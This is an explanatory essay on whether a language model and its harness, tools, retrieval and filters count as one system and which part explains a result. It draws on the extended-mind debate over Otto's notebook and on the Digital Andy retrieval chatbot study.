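# Model or system: whether a language model and its tools count as one thing, and which part explains what they do

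## What the parts are and what people call the whole

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all contain language models, but few people use a language model by itself. Ordinary software between the user and the network adds instructions that the user never sees, fetches documents, runs calculations and sometimes blocks an answer before it reaches the screen.

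When such a product does something impressive or foolish, people usually credit or blame "the model". They may be right, but the software around the network may also have contributed. Researchers and engineers have argued for some years about what to call the whole. Two substantive questions underlie that argument: whether the network and the software around it form one system, and how anyone could find out which of them produced a particular result.

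### A multiplication, step by step

Suppose that someone opens an assistant on a phone and asks for 48,271 times 9,306. The correct answer is 449,209,926.

The app puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, in front of the user's question before the network receives it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation. The prompt supplies current information, such as the names of Anthropic's latest products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Updates to it do not apply to developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface, so the same weights can receive the same question with different text in front of it. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, but not the versions used when web search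 is on.

The system prompt comes with a list of tools. A tool is a program or service outside the weights, such as a calculator, a search engine or a Python interpreter. The model receives only a description of each tool, which gives its name, purpose and required input format.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes what happens next. The model cannot run a program and can only write a request in a fixed format, which here might contain one line of Python with the two numbers in it. The developer's or Anthropic's software runs the code and adds the output to the conversation. The network then processes the longer conversation and produces the sentence the user will read, which includes 449,209,926. If it produces another tool request instead, the cycle repeats. The software that builds the input, carries out the tool calls and determines when to stop is called the harness, though some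 people call it the scaffold.

A model's training ended before today, so its weights contain nothing about today's news, and the news has to be supplied in the input. Retrieval means fetching stored text and adding it to the input before the model answers. Some products search before running the model, while in others the model writes the search request itself. With Anthropic's search tool, both the searches and the model run on Anthropic's servers, and a single question can lead to several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

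The last part, in some products, is an output filter, a separate check that can withhold an answer. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) explain in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* that a developer would want one because training influences a model but can almost never guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe the cycle in symbols. At step $t$ the harness assembles a context $c_t$ from the goal, the instructions and what has happened so far. The model $M$ then generates a proposal, $y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$, a piece of text drawn from the probabilities that $M$ gives for that context. The proposal is distinct from the action $a_t$ that the harness executes, and one proposal may lead to no action or to several. They list six jobs for the harness: turning raw feedback into something the model can use,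 assembling the context, controlling retries and stopping, carrying out actions, keeping records between steps, and enforcing permissions and budgets. The agent as a whole is $H[M]$, a harness $H$ applied to a model $M$. They use "environment" for the files or records that the agent works on, which are part of neither the harness nor the model.

In the multiplication, the weights hold whatever skill at arithmetic the model has, and also its readiness to write a tool request in the right form. The interpreter, the system prompt, the fetched news, the cycle and the filter all lie outside the weights. This division is less clean than it looks on a diagram, because training can fit the weights to a particular tool. For a handful of common tools, Anthropic has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact request formats, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more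 reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a drawback of this practice. The makers of the coding products Claude Code and Codex train their models with the harness in the loop, and a model can then get worse when somebody changes how a tool works.

The weights alone don't determine a model's output. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can give different outputs for the same input depending on the inference engine, the program that runs the network. Over many steps, one small difference can change the next tool call and everything after it.

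### Names for the whole

The computational linguist Tal Linzen wanted to keep the term "language model" narrow. In a post quoted in an essay by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, Linzen complained of "terminological creep" and wrote that science goes better with a clear definition. Linzen's example of a definition was a network "trained with self-supervision only", meaning one that has learned purely by predicting raw text. In Linzen's view, such a network combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model, even if it looks like one to a customer of OpenAI's programming interface.

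This usage makes it easy to see what text prediction can achieve unaided, which a linguist would want to know. Taken literally, though, the sample definition excludes nearly every commercial model, even without tools. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* illustrates this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained only to predict text. When asked to say in iambic pentameter who was president in 1880, it continued with a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor. Today's assistants answer such questions because their makers train them further, starting with practice at following instructions. Linzen's point about Python still holds under a looser definition, in which "model" means the trained network, whatever its training, because the network doesn't include the interpreter. "Bare model" is a convenient term for the network running without tools, retrieval or software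 to steer it over several steps.

Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* proposes calling the combination of a language model and its tools an "LLM-equipped software tool" (LLM is short for large language model). He is concerned with which part gets credit for the results. A model with a calculator will probably do arithmetic more accurately than one that only predicts text, and someone building a maths tutor needs to know whether the model or the calculator produced the good results. If an LLM and a calculator did X together, the claim that "LLMs can do X" is under-specified at best, and at worst leads the tutor's builder to buy the wrong thing.

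That is hard to dispute, but Trott's phrase has a slant. Its noun is "software tools", which makes the model a piece of equipment for them. That suits an accounting program with a button for writing summaries. It suits a modern agent poorly, because the model's output determines each next step and the software mostly carries it out. Zaharia and colleagues treat this as a basic design choice between ordinary code that controls the process and calls the model, and a model that controls the process and calls the tools. Trott's phrase covers both designs without distinguishing them.

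Zaharia and colleagues defined a "compound AI system" as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which can include repeated calls to a model, retrievers and tools. An AI model, by contrast, is only a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next piece of text. They divided the early 2024 version of ChatGPT Plus into a language model, a web browser, a code interpreter and an image generator. They also claimed that leading results increasingly came from compound systems.

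The most telling example from Zaharia and colleagues is Gemini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Google reported 90.04%, using software that drew 32 worked answers to each question from the model and returned the most popular one if enough of them agreed. With a simpler method, putting five sample questions in the prompt, Gemini scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Whether Gemini scored above or below GPT-4 therefore depended on a procedure that was not in Gemini's weights. Zaharia and colleagues' broader claim has less support, because they list prominent cases without counting how many leading results came from models alone. Their figure that 60% of applications use retrieval comes from Databricks, which sells software for building such systems, and it measures what businesses do, which need not be what works best. Two years later, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) similarly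 argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability come without any change to the underlying model.

The term "compound AI system" makes it clear that there are parts but gives little information about how they relate, since it covers both a chatbot with a search box and an agent that writes software all day. Any list of the parts also goes out of date, because features of systems move into models, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes. For example, users found that models did better when a prompt asked them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI later trained that behaviour into the weights of its o1 model.

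Engineers have mostly settled on another formula. Trivedy, who works at LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, writes that "Agent = Model + Harness" and adds that "if you're not the model, you're the harness." Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, defines a coding agent in almost the same way and complains that people spent two years arguing about which model is smartest and overlooked the other half of the system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

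Writers agree less on these terms than they seem to. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began when one of its authors left a large machine-learning conference puzzled that nobody explained "harness" and "scaffold" the same way. Its glossary uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats, and "harness" for the machinery that runs the cycle, but notes that several products use "harness" for all of it. Writers also disagree about where the harness ends. Trivedy counts the file system as part of it, while Zhang and colleagues count a software project's files as part of the environment. Whether an agent that damages a file has damaged part of itself or part of the world therefore depends on the definition.

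The plus sign in the formula is misleading because it suggests that the model and the harness make separate contributions that can be added up, such as a number of points from each. Trivedy goes further and writes that the model contains the intelligence while the harness makes it useful. That may well be true of many agents, but it is a claim about causes, and the formula only lists parts.

### When "the model" will do

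It is still reasonable to call the whole assistant "the model". The user deals with one product that has one name and answers in one voice. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer 449,209,926 needs to know how reliable the whole assistant is, and learning that an interpreter calculated it wouldn't change what they do next. If the answer is wrong, they would complain to the same company whichever part produced it.

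A better argument for crediting the model is that its weights are much scarcer than its tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This wording credits the model and treats the tools as a condition, which is sensible in a safety document. Many people can supply a command line and an internet connection, but almost nobody can supply the weights, so anyone judging the danger of a release will want to know what the weights would let other people do.

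The shorthand misleads when someone credits the model with the same abilities in a different setting, for instance when calling the same weights through a programming interface with no interpreter attached. The name also may not refer to a single model. In August 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described GPT-5 as "a unified system" made up of a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, a router that chose between them, and smaller versions that took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI planned at the time to merge these into one model, but until then two people who asked GPT-5 a question might have received answers from different networks. Fortune (2025) quoted William Falcon, head of the company Lightning AI, as saying that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had used a router too, because OpenAI's models are a black box. Outsiders usually face this problem with a closed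 model, which people can use only through its owner's product or interface, and whose weights and surrounding software are undisclosed.

### Being a part and being the reason

All these names describe what the thing consists of. People then use them to explain its behavior, which is a separate question.

Counting the Python interpreter as part of the assistant doesn't settle which parts deserve credit for the multiplication. With the same parts available, the assistant can produce the same correct nine-digit answer in three ways, and the credit differs each time. In one run, the model wrote a request, the interpreter did the calculation, and the model copied out the result. In another, the model did not use the interpreter and answered from its weights. In a third, a rule written by a programmer detected two numbers with a multiplication sign between them and sent them to the interpreter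 before the model received any input.

Even within the first run, different parts explain different things. The digits are right because the interpreter computed them. The interpreter ran because the model called it, and the model may have called it because of its training or because the system prompt included an instruction to use Python for arithmetic.

A log of tool calls would distinguish the three runs. Ablation, which means switching off one part and leaving the rest unchanged, is a stronger test. The test here would be to turn off the interpreter, repeat the task with a few hundred multiplications, and measure how far accuracy falls. Without the interpreter, the model may work through long multiplication in text, in which case the fall measures the interpreter's advantage over that fallback. A small fall therefore wouldn't show that the interpreter had been unused.

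The size of the fall also depends on the model. An interpreter does nothing for a model that never writes tool requests, but it may make one that does much more accurate. The improvement needs both the interpreter and a model able to use it, so neither accounts for a fixed share. The part of a result that comes from the combination is called an interaction. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects for this reason to the standard practice of publishing one score per model, and calls for a way to decide whether a gain belongs to the model, the harness or their interaction. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) similarly argues that scores for whole systems measure what the parts achieve together, and that crediting one part takes a more specific comparison.

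Something can also explain what an assistant does without being part of it. Suppose the assistant answers the question about today's news wrongly because the search engine returned an article from last year, which the model summarised accurately. The old article explains the mistake, but most people would hesitate to call it part of the assistant.

Trott is more willing than most to count what a model uses as part of the system. He finds it odd to say that the internet is part of the tool, but suggests that one might count the model, the calls it made and at least the pages it opened in that operation as a coupled system, meaning one whose parts influence each other. The model's query determines which pages arrive, and the pages shape the next query. Trott chooses the parts by asking which components seem relevant to the behaviour. This is coherent, but it requires knowing what caused the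 behaviour before listing the parts, so the list can't be used to find the cause.

People who run tests have a more modest solution. They declare in advance where the line falls, which Zhu and colleagues call the candidate boundary. They compare this to motor racing, where a test bench can compare engines, while a lap time depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap does not show that the engine was better. They apply the same reasoning to filters. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service can reject a request under its content policy, and a test that looks only at answers may record the rejection as a failure at the task. The filter is part of the product the customer bought, but the rejection is very weak evidence about what the model can do.

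Zhou and colleagues likewise treat the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. They borrow from the philosophers' argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, without adopting its stronger claims about what a mind is. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agents, goes further. It rejects the picture of agents as models with auxiliary tools and argues that their quality emerges from the interaction of model, software, task and evaluation. That may be true, but establishing it takes experiments, not just a decision to draw the boundary widely.

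Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) adopt the engineers' equation in the first chapter of their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026. But when they discuss what such systems understand or know, they treat it as an open question whether the unit of analysis is the model, the system or the environment. An ability the bare model lacks may appear once a harness is added. In their example, models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until extra steps for reasoning and checking were added, after which they played reasonably well. They also argue that when an agent keeps a map in a file, its model of the world is a property of the system, and anybody can open and inspect it.

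They take each ability in turn rather than settle on one answer, because different studies are about different units. In several areas of their evidence table, researchers have looked inside a bare model's network, found something like a representation of a game board or of another person's belief, altered it and watched the answers change. For agents, the column for such experiments is empty in all five areas. This work needs access to the weights, which mostly restricts it to small models and narrow tasks. Nearly everything known about what an agent as a whole understands therefore comes from watching how it behaves.

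## Otto's notebook: the argument for counting a tool as part of a mind

Zhou and colleagues based their account of agents on an older argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers made this argument in *The extended mind* (1998), more than twenty years before the agents existed, and wrote about people using pencils, slide rules and pocket diaries. They argued that some thinking happens partly outside the head and, more boldly, that some beliefs are stored there. The paper lists the two in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.

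### From falling blocks to a museum address

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine a quarter turn, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to turn the shape on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds (200 to select the button and 100 for the rotation). The figures come from the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads.

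Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's rotations part of the player's thinking. The button does the same computation and differs mainly in being outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers say that nobody can appeal to that difference, because whether it matters is the question. They conclude that if, during a task, something in the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then that thing is part of the cognitive process. This became known as the parity principle.

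They call the player and the button together a "coupled system". Each influences the other, and taking the button away lowers performance, much as removing part of the brain would.

An obvious objection is that this coupling is too easy to undo, since a player who walks away from the console no longer has the button but still has a brain. Clark and Chalmers agree that the portable parts of the mind inside the head are worth studying by themselves, but they think the objection is really about reliability. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can rely on it, and brains aren't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

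Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends their argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour as Inga's memory guides hers.

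Many people respond that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the address itself when he read it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga that way. Saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it would add a step that explains nothing. Clark says Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory.

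Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the difference in their beliefs is in the notebooks too.

They don't think that every notebook qualifies. Otto's has four features that make the case convincing:

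- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers regard the requirement of past acceptance as debatable. A person might acquire an ordinary belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting it, so it would be odd to require past acceptance before a notebook entry can count as a belief.

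### Connected to a mind, or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's cognition because it interacts with the thinker. A nerve, for example, makes a muscle contract without being part of the muscle.

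Critics are right that interaction alone doesn't make two things one. A harness and a model influence each other, but that alone doesn't make the harness part of whatever understands the task. Clark and Chalmers require more than interaction, though: Otto's notebook entry has to function as a stored belief. Clark grants that a notebook by itself isn't cognitive, but points out that a single neuron isn't either. The claim is about a larger system that contains both the notebook and the neurons.

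Adams and Aizawa reply that somebody still has to explain what makes any process cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve "non-derived content", meaning content that doesn't depend on convention or agreement. A thought about 53rd Street has such content, whereas the ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because English speakers share conventions.

Clark offers a counterexample to this rule: Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. The stored words have conventional meanings, yet we would surely call this memory. The philosopher Levy, in a post on the Brains blog, gives a human example: songs that he learned by heart at school and would have to rehearse to find out what they are about. Adams and Aizawa are not much troubled by the Martians, since they claim only that human cognition happens to stay inside the brain and allow that it could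 be otherwise. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed account of non-derived content, so the rule can't settle where Otto's mind ends. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, quotes Adams and Aizawa admitting that it is unclear which objects have such content.

Adams and Aizawa also argue on empirical grounds that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars because they process information differently from DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers, which cannot do these things. Computers can now do all three, so these examples are no longer evidence of a difference, though computers may well do them in a different way from brains.

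Another critic, Keith Butler, argued that the brain always has the final say over what a person does, so the real cognitive system must be in the head. Clark replies by applying the same rule inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, the rule would exclude the rest of the brain, including all of Inga's long-term memory. Something can therefore be part of the system that makes a decision without having the final say over it.

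### A notebook does not forget like a brain

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts nearly all the facts about slide rules and notebooks. On Rupert's "embedded" view, cognition depends heavily on its surroundings, often in surprising ways, but remains in the organism, which uses the notebook as a tool. If this explains Otto's behaviour equally well, Rupert sees no reason to adopt the more radical view that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

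Rupert has a good example of how one thing can depend on another that isn't part of it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, the entry in Otto's notebook can explain why he walks to 53rd Street without being part of his mind. The Twin Otto case doesn't answer this objection, because it establishes only that changing the notebook changes the walk, which Rupert doesn't deny.

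Rupert's other argument comes from memory experiments. Participants learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then tells them that everyone on the list has divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook and keeps the second one open doesn't have this problem.

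People can also remember material better when they produce it themselves, an advantage that notebooks lack. In an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people who made up a sentence linking two words remembered the pair better than people who read one, such as "The cow chased the ball". With a notebook open during the test, it shouldn't matter who wrote the sentence. Rupert concludes that notebooks and human memory are different kinds of thing, and that a science of memory would lose a great deal by treating them as one. Rupert predicted the notebook results rather than measuring them, but it is hard to imagine them coming out otherwise.

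Defenders mostly accept the differences but deny that they matter. Clark says the claim was only that what Otto's notebook stores guides his reasoning and action in the same way as what Inga's brain stores, not that the two work alike. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) objects to using the details of human memory as the standard for what counts as cognitive. Wheeler argues that the standard should be an account of cognition that doesn't mention location, which could apply to brains and notebooks alike. Levy thinks Rupert's evidence supports the extended mind, since nobody would bother to extend their mind with something that had the same weaknesses as a brain.

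Levy's point explains why people use notebooks, but so does Rupert's embedded view. Wheeler's argument is better, though it needs an account of cognition that doesn't specify where cognition happens, and nobody has yet agreed on one. Rupert also argues that if memory is defined loosely enough to include notebooks, the category explains very little. Kaplan thinks the dispute is stuck because neither side has given an independent reason for comparing internal and external memory in fine detail or in broad outline.

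The right level of detail probably depends on what someone wants to predict. Knowing the address Otto has stored is enough to predict which street he will walk to, whether the address is in his notebook or his brain, but where he stored it matters a great deal for predicting how he will cope when the museum moves.

### Does Otto know every number in the phone book?

If the entries in Otto's notebook count as his beliefs, it isn't obvious what else would. Rupert's example is a telephone directory service. Otto can always call the operator, reaching the operator is easy, and he believes whatever number he hears. If constant use, availability and automatic acceptance were enough for belief, Otto would already have a true belief about the number of every person listed, which is absurd.

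The condition of past acceptance would remove the absurdity, since Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But Clark and Chalmers doubted the condition themselves, and Rupert thinks keeping it would seriously weaken their argument. Conscious acceptance happens in the head. If something outside the head counts as part of Otto's mind only after he has consciously accepted it, then what happens inside the head has a special status after all, and it becomes natural to describe the notebook as a tool that Otto uses.

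In *Memento's Revenge* Clark lists only the other three conditions and relies on automatic acceptance to limit what counts as part of the mind. Clark says Google on a phone fails that condition because people don't automatically believe what it returns. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers had similarly written that the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

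It is no longer unusual to carry a phone everywhere and believe the first search result, and someone who does so meets all three conditions about as well as Otto does. It also follows that a gullible person has a larger mind than a careful person with the same phone. This is a strange consequence for a theory of what people believe, though it isn't a contradiction, and Clark and Chalmers accept that some borderline cases have no definite answer. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, thinks arguments from parity always lead either to this "cognitive bloat" or to the deadlock over how detailed the comparison should be.

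Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook entry has as good a claim to be a belief as Inga's stored memory, but argues that if counting the entry as part of a mind leads to absurdity, then perhaps neither is part of one. On Gertler's view, a mind consists only of what a person is thinking and experiencing now. This keeps all tools out of the mind, but it also means that Inga's mind doesn't include the museum's address while she is thinking about lunch.

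### Changing the part and engaging the whole

Much of this argument is about how to use the words "mind" and "belief". Kaplan tries to get away from them with a test that the philosopher Carl Craver devised for mechanisms of any kind, called mutual manipulability. Let $\psi$ stand for what the whole does and $\phi$ for what a candidate part does. The part belongs to the mechanism if both of these hold:

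- If an experimenter sets $\phi$ to some value $\phi_1$, then $\psi$ changes to a value that depends on it, $f(\phi_1)$.
- If an experimenter sets $\psi$ to some value $\psi_1$, then $\phi$ changes to a value that depends on it, $f(\psi_1)$.

The functions may give probabilities instead of exact values. An intervention on a part must also affect the whole only through that part.

Kaplan takes the idea from experiments that neuroscientists already do. In the 1960s Vernon Mountcastle's group vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons in the touch area of the brain that fired in time with the vibration. The experimenters intervened on the whole and watched the part. In 1998 Ranulfo Romo's group trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys did the task as well as before. Together the experiments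 are good evidence that the neurons belong to the mechanism for telling vibrations apart.

The second condition excludes things that a mechanism merely needs. Cutting the electricity stops a toaster, but making toast does almost nothing to the generator at the power station, so the generator isn't part of the toaster. Ablations like those described earlier, such as turning off an assistant's Python interpreter, test only the first condition. The power supply meets that condition too, since turning it off would also lower the assistant's accuracy.

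The notebook passes the same test. Here the whole is Otto finding his way to the museum, and the part is the notebook supplying an address. The first condition holds because changing the part changes the whole. If somebody replaces "53rd" with "51st" without Otto noticing, he walks to 51st Street. The second holds because changing what Otto is doing changes what the notebook does. If we ask him to go to the museum, he takes it out and looks up the address, but if we ask him to hum a tune, he leaves it in his pocket. Streetlights fail the second condition. Otto can't read the notebook in the dark, but his trip to the museum doesn't switch the lights on.

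The notebook passes the test of mutual manipulability, but so would a guidebook that Otto consulted once and threw away, and Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to say that such a book held one of his beliefs. Looking up the address also changes only whether the notebook is open and in use, not what is written in it. Mutual manipulability can therefore show that the notebook played a part in this trip, but it gives no reason to say that Otto believed anything while the notebook was shut, which was the bold part of the thesis.

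Otto's legs also pass this test, which illustrates what Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, calls the challenge of trivial extendedness. In Krickel's example, leg movements belong to the mechanism by which somebody finds the exit of a maze, but nobody thinks this makes walking a kind of thought. Krickel therefore requires that a cognitive part also be "behavior unspecific". One way to apply this to Otto is to vary how he gets to the museum. If he gives the address to a taxi driver, his legs have little to do, but he still needs the notebook.

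The larger difficulty is choosing the whole. Craver's account also requires the part to lie inside the region of space and time that the whole activity occupies. The notebook is plainly inside "Otto finding his way to the museum". Rupert and Clark disagree about whether it is inside "Otto remembering the address", and no experiment on the notebook will settle the question. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, also on the Brains blog, attributes a technical objection as well to Baumgartner and Casini. A clean intervention has to change one thing independently of the other, and that may be impossible when one is part of the other.

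Even so, the test is an improvement, because two people who disagree about what "mind" means can agree on a task, change the address in Otto's notebook, and see where he goes.

### A ship's crew and a single search

Edwin Hutchins, whose 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild* influenced Clark and Chalmers, started with a different unit of study. His main example is the navigation of a large ship, which takes a team and its instruments. This approach, called distributed cognition, treats the team as a single system that can remember, detect things and test hypotheses. According to Rupert, Hutchins holds that the team can be in a cognitive state that none of its members is in.

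One advantage is that a researcher doesn't have to decide whose mind a chart belongs to. When a crew works out a ship's position, the researcher can follow the information from person to instrument to chart and see where an error enters. The researcher can do this without settling what it means for a group to have mental states, which Rupert, who sets groups aside, doubts we understand well.

Hutchins still has to say where the system stops. In a passage that Rupert quotes, Hutchins puts the boundary where there are "steep gradients in the density of interaction", roughly where components begin to interact much less. Kaplan's criticism of a similar proposal by Herbert Simon and John Haugeland also applies here. A toaster interacts strongly with its electricity supply, but the generator is not part of the toaster. Computers that share one huge calculation can exchange any amount of data and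 remain separate machines. Dense interaction is therefore evidence of where a system's parts are, but it can't define what counts as a part.

Trott draws on Hutchins and the extended mind in his account of language models and their tools. He shares the worry about cognitive bloat, since most things are causally connected to most other things. He therefore asks what is part of a given cognitive system, defined by a time, a place and particular causal relations, instead of what is part of a mind. When he uses a computer, the system needn't include every part of the computer, or even every part of his body. Likewise, he would count the pages that a model opens during a search, but not the whole internet.

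For a single search, this does limit the system's growth. A model that opens three pages has three pages in its system, however large the web is. Trott also avoids the odd result that a more gullible user makes the system larger, because a page counts if the model opened it, whether or not anyone believed it.

On Trott's approach, the notebook is part of the system only while Otto is using it, so the approach doesn't support the claim that he believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers would regard that as giving up the main point. The loss is small for someone who wants to know why an assistant gave a particular answer. It matters more for a model with its own permanent database, which is closer to Otto's situation than a web search is.

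Some of the swelling also returns if "operation" is defined broadly. One search is an operation, but so perhaps is a week of work by an agent that opens forty thousand pages. Shorter operations keep the system small but create a great many systems. Rupert warned about this years earlier, when he objected that any rule that makes a new system out of whatever helps us understand something could leave us with a huge number of systems, many of them extremely short-lived.

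Whether the model opened a page is also an unreliable guide to whether the page mattered. Suppose a search returns ten results, and the model opens three and takes its answer from one. Rewriting the two it opened but didn't use might change nothing, while rewriting one of the seven it never opened could move that page to the top of the results next time and change the answer completely. Trott says the system includes "at minimum" the pages accessed, which leaves room to add the search engine's ranking, and then perhaps the index behind it. How much to include depends on which changes would have altered the answer, and finding that out requires repeating the search with one thing changed at a time.

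## Digital Andy: is a model's database part of its memory?

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a chatbot they built to answer questions about Andy Clark's philosophy by searching his publications. They asked whether the database is part of the model's memory, as the notebook is part of Otto's in the example Clark helped invent. They could switch the search off, so they also saw how the model answered without it.

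### From a question to twenty paragraphs

Smart and colleagues started with 58 publications, totaling about 980,000 words. That was far too much text for the prompt of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they used, so they cut it into chunks in two ways. Cutting at paragraph breaks gave 7,931 chunks averaging roughly 120 words, and cutting at section headings gave 1,086 chunks averaging roughly 860 words.

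A second OpenAI network then turned each chunk into a vector, which here is a list of 1,536 numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, and passages with similar meanings usually get nearby positions. When a user asks a question, the app obtains a vector for the question too, and measures its distance from each chunk. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the distance is

$$d(q,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{1536}(q_i-p_i)^2.$$

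The app takes the 20 nearest paragraphs, or the 5 nearest sections, and puts them into the prompt with the question and an instruction to use them. A system prompt tells the model to impersonate Clark. None of this changes the model's weights. An earlier project instead trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so that the material ended up in the weights.

Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to GPT-3.5 under four conditions. In three, they instructed the model to impersonate Clark and gave it paragraph search, section search, or no search. In the fourth, it had no search and only the standard prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Under the standard prompt, the model replied that it was not familiar with "wideware", Clark's word for things outside the brain that contribute to thinking. When asked who Otto was, it commented on the Germanic origins of the name.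 It answered both questions correctly with either kind of search.

This comparison changes both the search and the instruction to impersonate Clark, so it doesn't show that the database produced the correct answers. The model also got both questions right with the instruction alone. The information was already in its weights, probably because its training text included Clark's work, and the model needed only a hint about which Otto the question meant.

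A question about Clark's cat, Lolo, gives better evidence for the database's role. When Smart and colleagues asked it, the app answered correctly only when it searched by paragraph. The app records which chunks each search returns. The top result of the paragraph search was a passage from a 2003 book by Clark that mentions Lolo, while the section search returned nothing about her. A single vector represents each whole section, so a passing mention of a cat hardly affects it. The model and the instruction were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the search supplied.

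The evaluation was informal. The authors judged the answers themselves and took only the model's first answer to each question. This is enough to show where Lolo came from, but not to reliably estimate how much the search improved the answers in general.

### Was the database doing anything?

Otto writes down the museum's address because he won't remember it. But GPT-3.5 already had a good deal of Clark's philosophy in its weights, so the database may mostly have supplied what the model would have produced anyway. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

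They answer it with a new version of Inga, whose memory is fine but who now looks addresses up in a notebook. She could have remembered 53rd Street, but this time she read it. Similarly, some people who can multiply 777 by 999 in their heads still use a pencil, and their ability to do it mentally doesn't change which method they used.

This is convincing as long as the model used the database. If Inga opens her notebook but relies on her memory, the notebook contributes nothing, though an observer couldn't tell. Smart and colleagues offer two signs that the model used the retrieved text. It occasionally mentioned "retrieved information" in its answers, although the prompt told it not to. Also, when they asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for the theory that brains work by minimising surprise, its answers included the connection with that theory only when search was on. The first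 sign is weak, since a model can mention a text without relying on it. The second is the same kind of evidence as Lolo, though less clear-cut.

A more direct test would copy the case of Twin Otto. An experimenter could change "53rd Street" to "51st Street" throughout the database and ask the model where Otto goes. The change is needed because, when the weights and the database agree, the experimenter can't tell which one the answer came from. Even then, the result would show only which source determines the answer when the two disagree.

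Smart and colleagues point out that the problem would not have arisen if they had filled the database with unpublished work. Redundancy depends on the model, the database and even the question. The model needed the search to identify Lolo, but not to identify Otto once it had the right instruction. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly conclude that, for language models in general, nobody can fix in advance the border between what happens inside the model and what emerges in the system, because it depends on the task, the form of the prompt and the tools available.

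### Whose memory is it?

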